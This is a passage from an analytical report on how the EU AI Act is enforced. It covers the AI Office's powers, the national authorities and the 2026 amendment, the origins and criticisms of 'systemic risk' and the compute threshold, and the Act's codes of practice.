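The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state, with the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor as observers. A&O Shearman describes its role as giving advice and helping national authorities apply the Act consistently. The Board has little influence in cases about models, and cannot open a case or change the outcome. The AI Office must consult the Board before an evaluation and inform it about other measures, and the Commission tells it about fines "as appropriate".

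The DSA's board of national coordinators is also advisory, but it comments on the Commission's preliminary findings against a platform, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of its views. The AI Act's negotiators did not give the AI Board this role.

The contrast with the European Data Protection Board is much greater. In the WhatsApp case, that board forced the Irish authority to impose a much heavier fine than it had proposed. If the Commission fined the imaginary American company too little, the AI Board could only object. This difference is partly a result of central supervision, because the data protection board settles disputes between national authorities, and for models there is only one authority. But the data protection board's binding decisions also allowed other regulators to overrule a lenient one, and the AI Act has no similar check on the Commission. The EU courts can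 increase a fine, but the fined company is unlikely to sue for an increase.

A&O Shearman sees a further risk to impartiality because the AI Office both enforces the rules and is responsible for developing the EU's own AI expertise and capabilities. An independent agency would avoid this conflict, and the legislators left that option open. Article 112, in the Council of the EU's text of the 2024 Act, requires the Commission itself to review and report on the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and, by August 2029, to report on whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the Act.

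## What stayed with national authorities and what the 2026 amendment moved

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce one chapter of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rest, including the bans on certain uses of AI and the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, grades exams or helps decide who receives welfare benefits. Those duties include requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

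Legislators left enforcement of the duties for high-risk systems with national authorities, as the 2021 proposal had done. This is the best evidence against the idea that they centralised enforcement for models simply because they had concluded from the GDPR that national enforcement does not work. Many high-risk systems use personal data to make decisions about individuals, which the GDPR also regulates, so that conclusion would have given legislators at least as much reason to centralise the duties for these systems.

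### How national authorities share a case

Suppose in 2028 a French company sells a recruitment tool that Austrian employers use, and the Austrian authority suspects the tool breaks the rules. Under the GDPR, the French authority would normally lead the case. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, the Austrian authority can investigate the tool on its own. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct the problem, and the company must do so for every copy it has sold in the EU.

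If the company doesn't comply in time, the Austrian authority can restrict the tool in Austria or take it off the market there. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, and the dispute procedure from the 2021 proposal applies, with tighter deadlines. The other states still have three months to object, or 30 days for a banned use of AI. But the Commission must settle a dispute within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a banned use. If nobody objects, the other national authorities must restrict the tool as well.

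The French authority therefore cannot hold up the case by doing nothing. For high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in several countries, Article 74 also provides for joint investigations, which the AI Office helps coordinate. But a company may have to deal with several authorities at once, and they may interpret the same rule differently.

This arrangement avoids the GDPR's worst bottleneck, but it is the ordinary procedure of EU product-safety law, so it may not have been designed for that purpose. It does not address staff shortages or differences between national procedures, two other faults of GDPR enforcement.

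In *Enforcement Design Patterns in EU Law*, Söderlund and Larsson (2024) distinguish centralised from decentralised enforcement. They class the GDPR as largely decentralised and use its record to discuss what decentralised enforcement could mean for the AI Act. They thus treat the GDPR as a guide to problems the AI Act may face, rather than as a model it has abandoned. Marcelin likewise reports researchers' view that the decentralised pattern still dominates in the Act and could lead to uneven enforcement.

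Söderlund and Larsson also ask why legislators chose this pattern. The drafting history suggests that they did so because the 2021 proposal followed a product-safety model and the Council supported it. The two scholars write that, over recent decades, enforcement of EU law has moved from the member states towards shared or central arrangements. The Commission's powers over models fit that trend, which began long before the GDPR.

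### Late appointments

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. In March 2026, according to Marcelin, the Commission's list contained contact points for only eight of the 27. The list may understate progress, because a country can be well advanced in choosing its authorities before its contact point is listed. But in February the industry group DIGITALEUROPE also found, in its *AI omnibus* (2026), that several countries were still setting up their authorities. In the same month Ireland asked the other governments to consider a German suggestion to extend the deadline, or to wait before starting infringement proceedings against countries that had missed it.

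The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Its recitals cite the late appointment of national authorities and the lack of technical standards and guidance as reasons. The missing standards would probably have forced a postponement even if the authorities had been appointed on time.

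Many countries did not have an authority in place when the AI Act required one. This failure differs from the GDPR's, since most countries had data protection authorities long before 2018 and the trouble was in how they handled cross-border cases.

### What the amendment moved

Article 75 of the 2024 Act already made an exception to national supervision by allowing the AI Office to supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was built on. This power was not expressly exclusive. The amendment made it exclusive and extended it to cases where two companies in the same corporate group develop the model and the system. It also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the DSA.

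If a model developer sells its own recruitment tool, the AI Office therefore supervises the tool, but a national authority supervises an almost identical one that another company builds on the same model. An employer that uses either tool answers to a national authority, because the AI Office supervises users of a system only if they belong to the same group as its provider.

Because X is a designated platform, the AI Office supervises its built-in chatbot, Grok, rather than an authority in Ireland, where X has its EU headquarters. The AI Office is therefore responsible for ensuring that Grok complies with the new ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

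National authorities keep four groups of systems even when one company makes both the model and the system:

- AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys
- AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and regulated financial institutions
- systems for use in the administration of justice

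These exceptions do not apply to AI inside very large platforms and search engines.

### The Commission's reasons and its staffing estimate

In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission said the change would strengthen governance and simplify the Act's application. For AI inside large platforms, it wanted to use its powers under the AI Act and the DSA coherently. The final recitals add that the AI Office's responsibility for systems should fit its existing responsibility for models, and that large platforms can cause "complex and large societal harms". None of the recitals on these powers mentions slow GDPR enforcement.

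The Commission also argued that central supervision would need fewer people. Its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national officials, estimates that the member states would together need 117 full-time posts to supervise these systems, while the Commission would need 53. The Commission could fill 15 of its posts by moving existing staff, and it proposed to pay for the other 38 from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme.

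Such a saving is plausible, since 27 authorities would otherwise each need some expertise in the same few companies' products. But 117 posts come to little more than four per country, and the countries still need specialists for all the systems they continue to supervise. The Commission was also estimating the benefits of expanding its own powers. The final law requires adequate resources for the AI Office, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the amount to the EU's annual budget.

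The amendment does add one source of funding. When a company has broken the rules, the AI Office can recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement in that case. This power comes from the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Unlike the DSA's annual fee, it raises money only when the AI Office finds an infringement.

### How the Council changed the text

The Commission had originally left the AI Office's powers over these systems vague and wanted to define them later in an implementing act, which it adopts itself after consulting national experts. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, drafted a compromise for discussion on 30 January, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act*. The governments responded with 226 pages of comments. According to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus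 on AI*, these showed a growing wish to regain control over sensitive parts of the text.

| Text | Systems that stay national although one company makes model and system | Where the AI Office's powers are defined |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | AI in regulated products | A later implementing act |
| Council draft, February 2026 | Also critical infrastructure | Partly in the law |
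| Council draft, March 2026 | Also police, borders, courts and financial institutions | Mostly in the law, with safeguards based on the DSA |
| Final amendment, July 2026 | The same groups | In the law, apart from some procedural details |

The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, moved the main rules on investigations and penalties into the law itself, but still let the Commission specify the powers further. Estonia objected to this, arguing that the EU treaties reserve essential matters such as investigative powers, penalties and fundamental rights for the legislators. The final text largely meets that objection by limiting the Commission to details such as how a company gets access to its file and how limitation periods run.

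The next draft gave companies more protection. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026) describes the rules on limitation periods, the rights of the defence and the publication of decisions as "based on the DSA". In the final version, the AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before it decides that the company has broken the law, and the company can see the file under agreed terms of disclosure. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on infringements and binding commitments.

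As a separate safeguard, the AI Office must apply for a judge's permission to carry out an inspection if national law requires it. The judge checks that any force or other coercion would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the decision to inspect. These limits on the national judge come from EU competition law.

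The new rules give the AI Office broader powers over the AI systems it supervises than it has over models. For those systems, it can inspect business premises, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, and accept commitments on any relevant duty. For models, it cannot inspect premises or impose daily penalties, and it can accept commitments only on systemic risk. A company that develops both a chatbot and its underlying model could therefore face an inspection as the chatbot's provider but not as the model's.

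There is no obvious principled reason for this difference. The legislators had eight months for the amendment, which supports the view that haste caused some of the omissions in 2023.

### The member states' objections

The governments' main objections appear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects comments from 21 member states ("MS"). The comments were due by 26 February.

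Ireland again defended the home-country rule. It urged caution about giving the Commission more power before anyone could assess whether the DSA's "novel division of competences" was a success, and warned that the change would undermine the rule beyond the AI Act. For AI inside large platforms, it proposed that the AI Office act only if the authority in the company's home country had not.

Ireland's proposal would have reversed the DSA's order of priority, under which the home authority gives way once the Commission opens a case. Ireland said the change would align the text more clearly with the DSA, but it resembled the Commission's first DSA draft of 2020 more than the final law. The legislators rejected it. Ireland's request to wait for evidence was more reasonable, because the DSA's central enforcement was less than three years old.

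Germany supported central supervision for large platforms and, in general, for systems from providers of models with systemic risk, but it was sceptical about going further. Its best argument was that responsibility for supervision would depend on who had developed the model rather than on how risky the system was, as the two recruitment tools illustrate. The Commission answered that the AI Office would take over only systems from companies whose models or platforms the Commission already supervised. This sensibly avoids duplicate investigations of one company, but it still treats competing products inconsistently.

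Germany also wanted to leave all AI for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance to financial supervisors. The final exception covers only systems that financial institutions provide. A credit-scoring tool that a model developer makes and sells to banks therefore appears to fall under the AI Office, although the banks that use it remain under national supervision.

Austria argued that police, border authorities and courts need an independent national supervisor, and that the AI Office "cannot by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". The Commission had already argued in December that the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but is not one, so the independence requirements for national authorities do not apply to it. The Commission added that it also enforces competition law and other digital laws without needing a separate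 agency.

The first part of that reply is a legal argument that leaves open the main question of whether a political body should have these powers at all. The exceptions for police, borders and courts gave Austria much of what it wanted in practice. But the legislators did not accept its requests to leave enforcement against banned uses of AI to national authorities, or to hold the AI Office to the same standards of independence as those authorities.

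Other governments had more specific requests, with mixed results:

- **Estonia** wanted to limit the AI Office to cross-border cases, because it doubted that exclusive powers were compatible with subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do so well enough themselves. The final text has no such limit.
- **Spain** worried that the Commission would both approve some high-risk systems before sale and police them afterwards. The final text requires it to entrust the prior checks to outside bodies.
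- **Portugal** asked how national authorities would learn of serious incidents that companies report to the AI Office. The AI Office must now pass the information on promptly to the authority in the provider's country.
- **Sweden** wanted authorities to be able to refuse requests for help that would seriously disrupt their own work. The amendment does not give them that right.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March and, on 16 June, the text it had agreed with the Council, according to the European Parliament (2026). Under the agreed text, a national authority that has good reason to suspect an infringement can send the AI Office a reasoned request to act. The Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. This helps prevent the silent inaction that critics complained of under the GDPR. But the Office has no deadline for finishing an investigation,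 and a national authority cannot take over a case if the Office refuses to act.

### A more open link to the DSA

The 2026 amendment connects the AI Act to the DSA much more openly than the 2024 text did. In 2024 the legislators reused the DSA's wording for the Commission's powers over models, but the recital explaining those powers does not mention the DSA. In 2026 they justified the new powers over AI in large platforms by citing the DSA's existing enforcement system, and the Council's chair named the DSA as the source of several safeguards.

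Article 75 now refers to services designated under the DSA, so the DSA's threshold of 45 million users helps determine who enforces the AI Act. The draft report of April 2022 had already taken that figure from the DSA. For AI inside a designated service, the assessment is meant to start with the risk assessments, countermeasures and audits that the DSA already requires, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act separately.

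This openness concerns platforms. For systems that model developers build themselves, the stated reason is that the AI Office already supervises models, and the DSA is at most an indirect influence.

The AI Act and the DSA also remain more separate in practice than the Commission suggested. Under recital 32 of the amendment, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, and a company under investigation will often have good reason to refuse. The Commission had told governments in December 2025 that cooperation was assured because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also enforces the DSA.

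## Where the term "systemic risk" came from and what it does

The DSA and the AI Act both require certain companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The AI Act's negotiators very probably took the term from the DSA, along with part of the wording that defines it. But under the AI Act, a model is classed as having systemic risk mainly because of the amount of computing used to train it, a test that comes from research on frontier AI safety.

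### From banks to platforms

EU legislators first used the term in a 2010 financial regulation, according to Palumbo (2026) in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*. The regulation set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Its definition of systemic risk, quoted by Carey (2025) in *Regulating Uncertainty*, covers financial disruption that could have "serious negative consequences" for the EU's internal market and the wider economy. In the classic example, one bank collapses, the banks that lent to it lose their money, and some of them collapse too.

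The term was already spreading beyond finance. As Carey recounts, a 2003 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, applied it to anything that threatens the systems a society depends on, such as health care, transport and telecommunications.

The DSA brought the term to online platforms in 2022 without defining it. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to look for systemic risks in the design, functioning and use of their services at least once a year. It names four categories, which CMPF, a research centre on media freedom, summarises as follows:

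- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and of the media
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, well-being and children

Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has found. Palumbo reads the four categories as an open list, so a company may have to deal with other risks.

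The DSA keeps little of the term's financial meaning. The scale of a service matters more than the links between its parts, so a video platform that recommends extreme diets to millions of teenagers creates a systemic risk even though no chain of failures follows.

### The AI Act's definition

The AI Act does define the term, in Article 3(65). A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Another definition in the Act explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
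2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which means from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
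| Definition | None, only categories of harm | Article 3(65) |
| Source of the risk | Design, functioning and use of a service | High-impact capabilities of a model |
| How it spreads | Through a service with many users | Through products built on the model |
| Main trigger for the extra duties | 45 million monthly users in the EU | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations |
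| How a company can contest its status | In court | By arguing its case to the Commission, and then in court |

A new model with a few hundred customers can therefore fall into the AI Act's category, while a platform with a few hundred users could never fall under the DSA's extra duties. Palumbo acknowledges this difference but thinks the two concepts are close in practice, because the AI Act's list of harms looks closed but includes "society as a whole", which can cover almost anything. Palumbo also sees little difference between the DSA's risks "in the Union" and the AI Act's impact on the "Union market", since both laws serve the internal market. This is convincing about the harms, but the sources of risk still differ, because a DSA risk need not involve any advanced technology.

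The drafts show where some of the wording came from. On 28 November 2023 Spain, which chaired the Council, sent the other governments a definition of "systemic risk at Union level". The Council of the EU note defined it as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities "with the potential to cause serious negative impact on products, capital and services" and on society. This wording is much closer to the 2010 financial definition than to the DSA.

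The economic wording was gone by the Spanish draft of 7 December, which Kutterer (2024) analysed in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. That draft already had the phrase "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The negotiators almost certainly took it from Article 34 of the DSA, which uses "actual or foreseeable negative effects" in three of its four categories. They kept the link to high-impact capabilities, which has no counterpart in the DSA.

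### How a model enters the category

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators should establish with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. Few such tools existed in 2023, so a model is also presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, with numbers that may have decimals.

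For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six operations per parameter.

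For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, 20% above the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9.6 × 10^24 operations and stay just below it. A model with only 70 billion parameters would exceed the threshold if trained on 24 trillion tokens. The presumption therefore depends on the total computation used in training, and a smaller model can exceed the threshold when a larger one does not.

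A developer can also multiply the speed of its chips by the time they ran, a method Kutterer describes. If 10,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The legal threshold is a total number of operations, however long the training takes, although Kutterer and Carey both describe it as a speed, in operations per second. According to Carey, the total includes later fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. Carey estimates that about 25 models were above the threshold in 2025, all from private companies.

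The DSA's user threshold represents a tenth of the EU's population. The AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 has no comparable basis and was a rough way to pick out the most advanced models of 2023. Compute is more practical because a developer can calculate it before training a model but can count the model's users only after release, when the harm may already have started. However, compute doesn't measure how many people a model affects.

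Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition. The provider may argue that the model still presents no systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties in Article 55 apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the model's autonomy and reach. Carey complains that the annex does not explain how to weigh these criteria against each other.

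### What came from the Digital Markets Act

The right to contest a classification probably came from the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Kutterer points out that a platform has to go to court to challenge its designation under the DSA, while the DMA lets a company argue that it is not a "gatekeeper" even if it meets the numerical criteria.

The texts support this. Article 3 of the DMA allows a company to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally, although it meets" the thresholds, it should not be designated a gatekeeper. The Spanish draft of 28 November contains the same ten-word phrase. The Commission also had recent experience with the procedure. In September 2023, as Kutterer notes, it had opened investigations into arguments by Microsoft and Apple that services such as Bing and iMessage were not gateways.

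The annex's threshold of 10,000 business users is probably a second borrowing, this one from the DMA. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market if at least that many registered business users in the EU have access to it. The DMA's test for gatekeepers uses the same number, alongside 45 million end users. Businesses are the main customers for many models, so their figure was the more natural one to copy.

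Lawmakers were already in the habit of borrowing from these laws. While Parliament was working on the AI Act's penalties, Tudorache told Agence Europe that members had looked at the DSA and the DMA to be consistent with them.

### The negotiations of October to December 2023

Parliament had wanted a single set of rules for all foundation models. An earlier paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, warned that this could entrench the market leaders, because smaller developers would struggle with the full set of duties. It proposed separating "systemically important" models from the rest and presented this as following the DSA. It argued that large developers could better afford the costs and that a mistake by a small firm with few customers would do less damage.

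This was an explicit recommendation to copy the DSA's structure, and it used a phrase that banking regulators apply to the largest banks. Its author thanked Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the AI Act. The idea could therefore have reached the negotiations through him, although this does not prove that anyone there adopted it from Bruegel.

Spain circulated its own plan on 17 October, according to a Euractiv report reproduced in apDC's *AI Act* (2023). European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement from an industry association and three companies, describes three tiers:

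- **All foundation models** would have transparency duties.
- **"Very capable" foundation models**, which the law would identify by their training compute, would have additional duties, including tests by vetted outsiders.
- **General-purpose systems "at scale"**, which the law would identify by their number of business or retail users, would form a tier of their own.

The tier for systems "at scale" applied the DSA's logic to AI, but the tier for "very capable" models did not, because it applied regardless of how many people used them. Gulf News reported before the October trilogue that negotiators backed "a similar tiered approach" to the DSA's. It cited people familiar with the talks for the plan, but the comparison with the DSA was the reporter's own, so it is weak evidence of what the negotiators had in mind.

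In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google opposed both of the upper tiers. It argued that two models trained with equal compute would pose different dangers if one developer checked its data and tested constantly and the other did neither. It also objected to relying on the number of users, because a tool for a few decision-makers in a critical sector could do great harm, while millions of people might use a model for trivial tasks. Google preferred to test what models can do, much as regulators crash-test cars, and to leave the details to a code of practice.

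The comparison with crash tests is a good one, but Google conceded that the AI tests were still at an early stage and that capability is not the same as risk. In 2023, its proposal would have left the law with no workable way to decide which companies had the extra duties. Google also had an obvious interest in the outcome. The European AI Forum shared Google's doubts about compute and added that developers could easily get around a fixed threshold. It wanted to base the tiers on openness instead, with lighter duties for developers that published their models and documentation.

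The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that a deal on tiers seemed close after the trilogue of 24 October. Spain's drafts of early November called models in the upper tier "high-impact". On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that referred instead to models with "systemic risks". It probably took the term from the DSA, which it had proposed and had just begun to enforce against the largest platforms.

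The next day France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self regulation" of foundation models, according to Kelly's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that the three countries still did not support Spain's approach at the end of the month, before the ambassadors' meeting of 1 December.

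In its text of 28 November, Spain used the Commission's term and combined two of the October tiers into one category. A model would qualify for that category with either a large amount of compute or a large number of business users.

| Text | Name of the upper tier | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish paper, 17 October | "Very capable" models, and separately systems "at scale" | Compute for models, users for systems |
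| Spanish drafts, early November | "High-impact" models | Still under discussion |
| Spanish text, 28 November | Models with systemic risk | 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users |
| Final Act | Models with systemic risk | 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision that can take reach into account |

On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, urged the negotiators to follow the DSA more closely. It argued that a model's tier should depend on its effect on people, using measures such as the number of customers, queries and products built on the model. It suggested compute as a fallback if nobody could measure impact by the time the law applied.

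The negotiators instead kept compute as the automatic trigger, lowered the threshold tenfold, and moved the number of business users to the annex. Reach may still matter more than this suggests. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, quotes recital 111, under which a significant impact on the market due to reach can be enough for a model to present systemic risk. But Article 3(65) requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot override an article, so it is uncertain whether the Commission could designate a widely used model that lacks those capabilities.

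### The influence of frontier safety research

The compute threshold has a much better match outside EU law. Kutterer quotes a July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, which suggested, as one simple approach, assuming that any model above a certain amount of compute could have dangerous capabilities. Its example was 10^26 operations, the number in Spain's November text. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 also used 10^26 as the threshold for a duty to report to the US government, so Spain may have taken the figure from there. The negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 before settling on 10^25.

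Similar proposals had reached the EU debate directly. In September 2023, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, from the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, recommended the strictest duties for cutting-edge models from about ten providers. It proposed sorting models by the generality of their capabilities, using training compute as a substitute until better measures existed. Article 51 works in much the same way, since capability is the legal test and compute creates a presumption that the Commission can update.

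The recital that explains systemic risk draws on both the DSA and frontier safety research. Some of its examples could come from the DSA, including harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Others are typical of frontier safety research, such as easier weapons development, stronger cyberattacks and models that copy themselves or train other models. Kutterer thinks time pressure, the public debate about existential risk and the similarity to the DSA's systemic risks all played a part. The drafts fit that account well. The DSA supplied the name and the language of harm, while frontier safety research supplied the idea that a model's capabilities can make it dangerous even if few people use it.

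### Models inside large platforms

A company can have duties under both the DSA and the AI Act. Palumbo gives the example of Meta, whose image generator, Imagine, is part of Facebook and Instagram. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a very large platform or search engine contains a model with systemic risk, the risk management that the DSA requires covers the model too. The Commission should then presume that the company has met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

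The exception could be large. Meta's DSA assessment should cover fake election images from its generator. It would not necessarily cover a chatbot's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, because the DSA's categories reflect the harms of a communication service. Meta would still have to assess risks like this under the AI Act.

Kutterer raises three concerns about the presumption. It seems to assume that the platform developed the model itself, when the platform may have bought it from another company. It also assumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Finally, smaller models can cause the same harms on a platform but fall outside the AI Act's category. This last concern is the least serious, because the DSA applies to the platform whatever model it uses. But if the platform bought its model, its DSA assessment should not excuse the developer, which may sell the same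 model to hundreds of other customers.

Palumbo sees the recital as a sign that the two concepts of systemic risk are similar. It does show that legislators expected them to overlap, but the exception for other risks shows that they did not consider them identical. The presumption also has limited legal force because it appears only in a recital.

### Criticisms of the concept

Kutterer finds the AI Act's definitions circular. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the Act defines those by comparison with the most advanced models, without identifying any capability as dangerous. Kutterer also went through the risks that OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time, and found that developers had already seen most of them, including bias, disinformation and invented facts, in smaller models. The main new risk came from connecting the model to other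 systems. If "specific" is read strictly, most of the listed risks would fall outside the definition.

The Commission could answer that "specific to" also covers risks that advanced capabilities make much worse. The recital supports this reading, because it mentions false and discriminatory content, which small models can also produce. This reading makes the definition usable, though still circular.

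Kutterer and Carey expect the compute threshold to work less well over time. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from less training, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. Carey adds that models can improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, which the threshold does not measure because it counts only training compute. Carey compares the threshold to EU rules on fishing nets that aimed to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned catching the large fish, because this removed those most likely to produce large offspring.

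The AI Act allows for such changes by letting the Commission amend the threshold without a new law and designate individual models that fall below it. But each designation takes evidence and staff, so designations cannot fully replace an up-to-date threshold. Carey also argues that the category undermines legal certainty. That seems right for capabilities and reach, but much less so for compute, which a company can calculate itself.

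Palumbo's objection applies to both the DSA and the AI Act. In finance, it is reasonably clear which system is at risk, but these laws do not identify the social systems they protect, and researchers have no agreed method for measuring threats to those systems. If an algorithm treats thousands of people unfairly, it is unclear when the harm to individual rights becomes a systemic risk. Palumbo thinks the term should cover both risks to social systems, such as public debate, and risks that arise from large technical systems.

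According to Kutterer, a study of Russian disinformation that the Commission published in 2023 assessed systemic risk by combining the severity of a piece of content with the size of its audience. The more dangerous the content, the fewer people had to see it for the risk to become systemic. If this method were applied to AI models, usable instructions for a biological weapon could create a systemic risk with a handful of users, while slightly biased job advertisements would do so only at a very large scale. The same principle could justify both the DSA's focus on reach and the AI Act's focus on capabilities. Kutterer cautions that the method does not transfer directly, because a model's answers are not public in the way platform posts are.

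Palumbo and Carey also worry about who decides what counts as a systemic risk. Both laws leave the first assessment to the companies, which have a commercial interest in the result. Palumbo calls this power "quasi-regulatory" because companies have to balance values such as public security and free expression, as legislators and governments normally do. Under the DSA, for example, a platform may restrict legal posts to reduce the risk of disinformation. No European court has yet confirmed that the law can require this.

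The companies know their models best, so some reliance on them is unavoidable, and the Commission can challenge their assessments. Carey predicts more specifically that companies will favour risks that engineers can measure. The code of practice for models partly supports this. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, its four main risks are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, while fundamental rights are in a secondary category.

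Finally, Carey objects that the Act addresses systemic risk in models, although people encounter it in the products built on them. Unless such a product counts as high-risk, its provider must do little more than label AI-generated content. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office can examine a model together with most of its developer's own products, but the systemic-risk duties still apply only to the model.

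## Codes of practice and their models

The AI Act gives few details on how providers of general-purpose models should document them or manage systemic risk. Article 56 leaves those details to codes of practice, which providers may choose to sign. The first code came out in July 2025 and covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

### What a code does

The AI Office organises the drafting of codes of practice. Article 56 allows it to invite model providers and national authorities to take part. Civil society groups, academics, downstream companies and independent experts may "support the process". The AI Office and the AI Board then assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their conclusion. The Commission may also approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU.

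A signatory can prove compliance more simply, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let it rely on the code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an agreed technical specification of the kind used in product-safety law. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a March 2025 Q&A, adds that the AI Office may take the code into account when it monitors a provider or sets a fine.

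This benefit has limits. The Commission says that the code does not create a presumption of conformity, under which the regulator would start by assuming that signatories comply. The text of the Act supports the Commission, because Article 53(4) reserves the presumption for harmonised standards. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, write instead that signatories can use the code as a "presumption of conformity".

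A provider that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties but must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. For example, a signatory that tests its model for hacking ability can point to the steps in the code, while a non-signatory has to describe its own tests and explain why they are good enough. The Commission has said non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

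If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have written binding "common rules" itself. This gave providers a reason to help draft the code, since the Commission's rules might have suited them less.

The meaning of "general validity" is unclear. Kutterer and Karathanasis compare it to German labour law, under which the state can extend a wage agreement to employers that never signed it. On that reading, the Commission could impose the code on every model provider, which is hard to reconcile with Article 53(4), since that article expressly allows other ways to comply. The Commission has not tested the point. In September 2026, it still described the code in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a "voluntary tool" that it and the AI Board had confirmed as adequate.

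### Three possible models

Article 40 of the GDPR lets industry associations write codes of conduct, which a data protection authority approves. A company can use an approved code to help demonstrate compliance, and authorities consider the code when they set fines. The Commission can also give a code "general validity within the Union". The AI Act's codes have all three features. The DSA's article on codes does not contain the phrase about general validity. Kutterer and Karathanasis consider the GDPR's codes perhaps the closest precedent for the AI Act's. They also report that, as of March 2025, the Commission had never given a GDPR code general validity, so the AI Act's negotiators copied a power that had not been tested.

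Much of the AI Act's procedure for codes of practice comes from Article 45 of the DSA. The GDPR requires authorities to "encourage" codes, while the DSA requires the Commission and the board of national coordinators to "encourage and facilitate" them "at Union level". Article 56 of the AI Act repeats both of the DSA's additions. The draft article on codes in the Council of the EU note of 28 November 2023 also uses the same words as Article 45 in requiring performance indicators and reporting to "take into account differences in size and capacity between different participants". In the final Act, the AI Office and the AI Board assess the code together and publish the result, as the Commission and the coordinators' board do under the DSA.

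The DSA's best-known code predates the law. Platforms and advertisers agreed on the Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, and critics complained that it had no enforcement mechanism. A stronger version followed in 2022, and in July 2025 it became a code of conduct under the DSA. The AI Act probably took the term "code of practice" from this code, since both the GDPR and the DSA say "code of conduct". The drafters also had a practical reason to avoid "code of conduct", because the AI Act already used that term for voluntary commitments about lower-risk AI systems.

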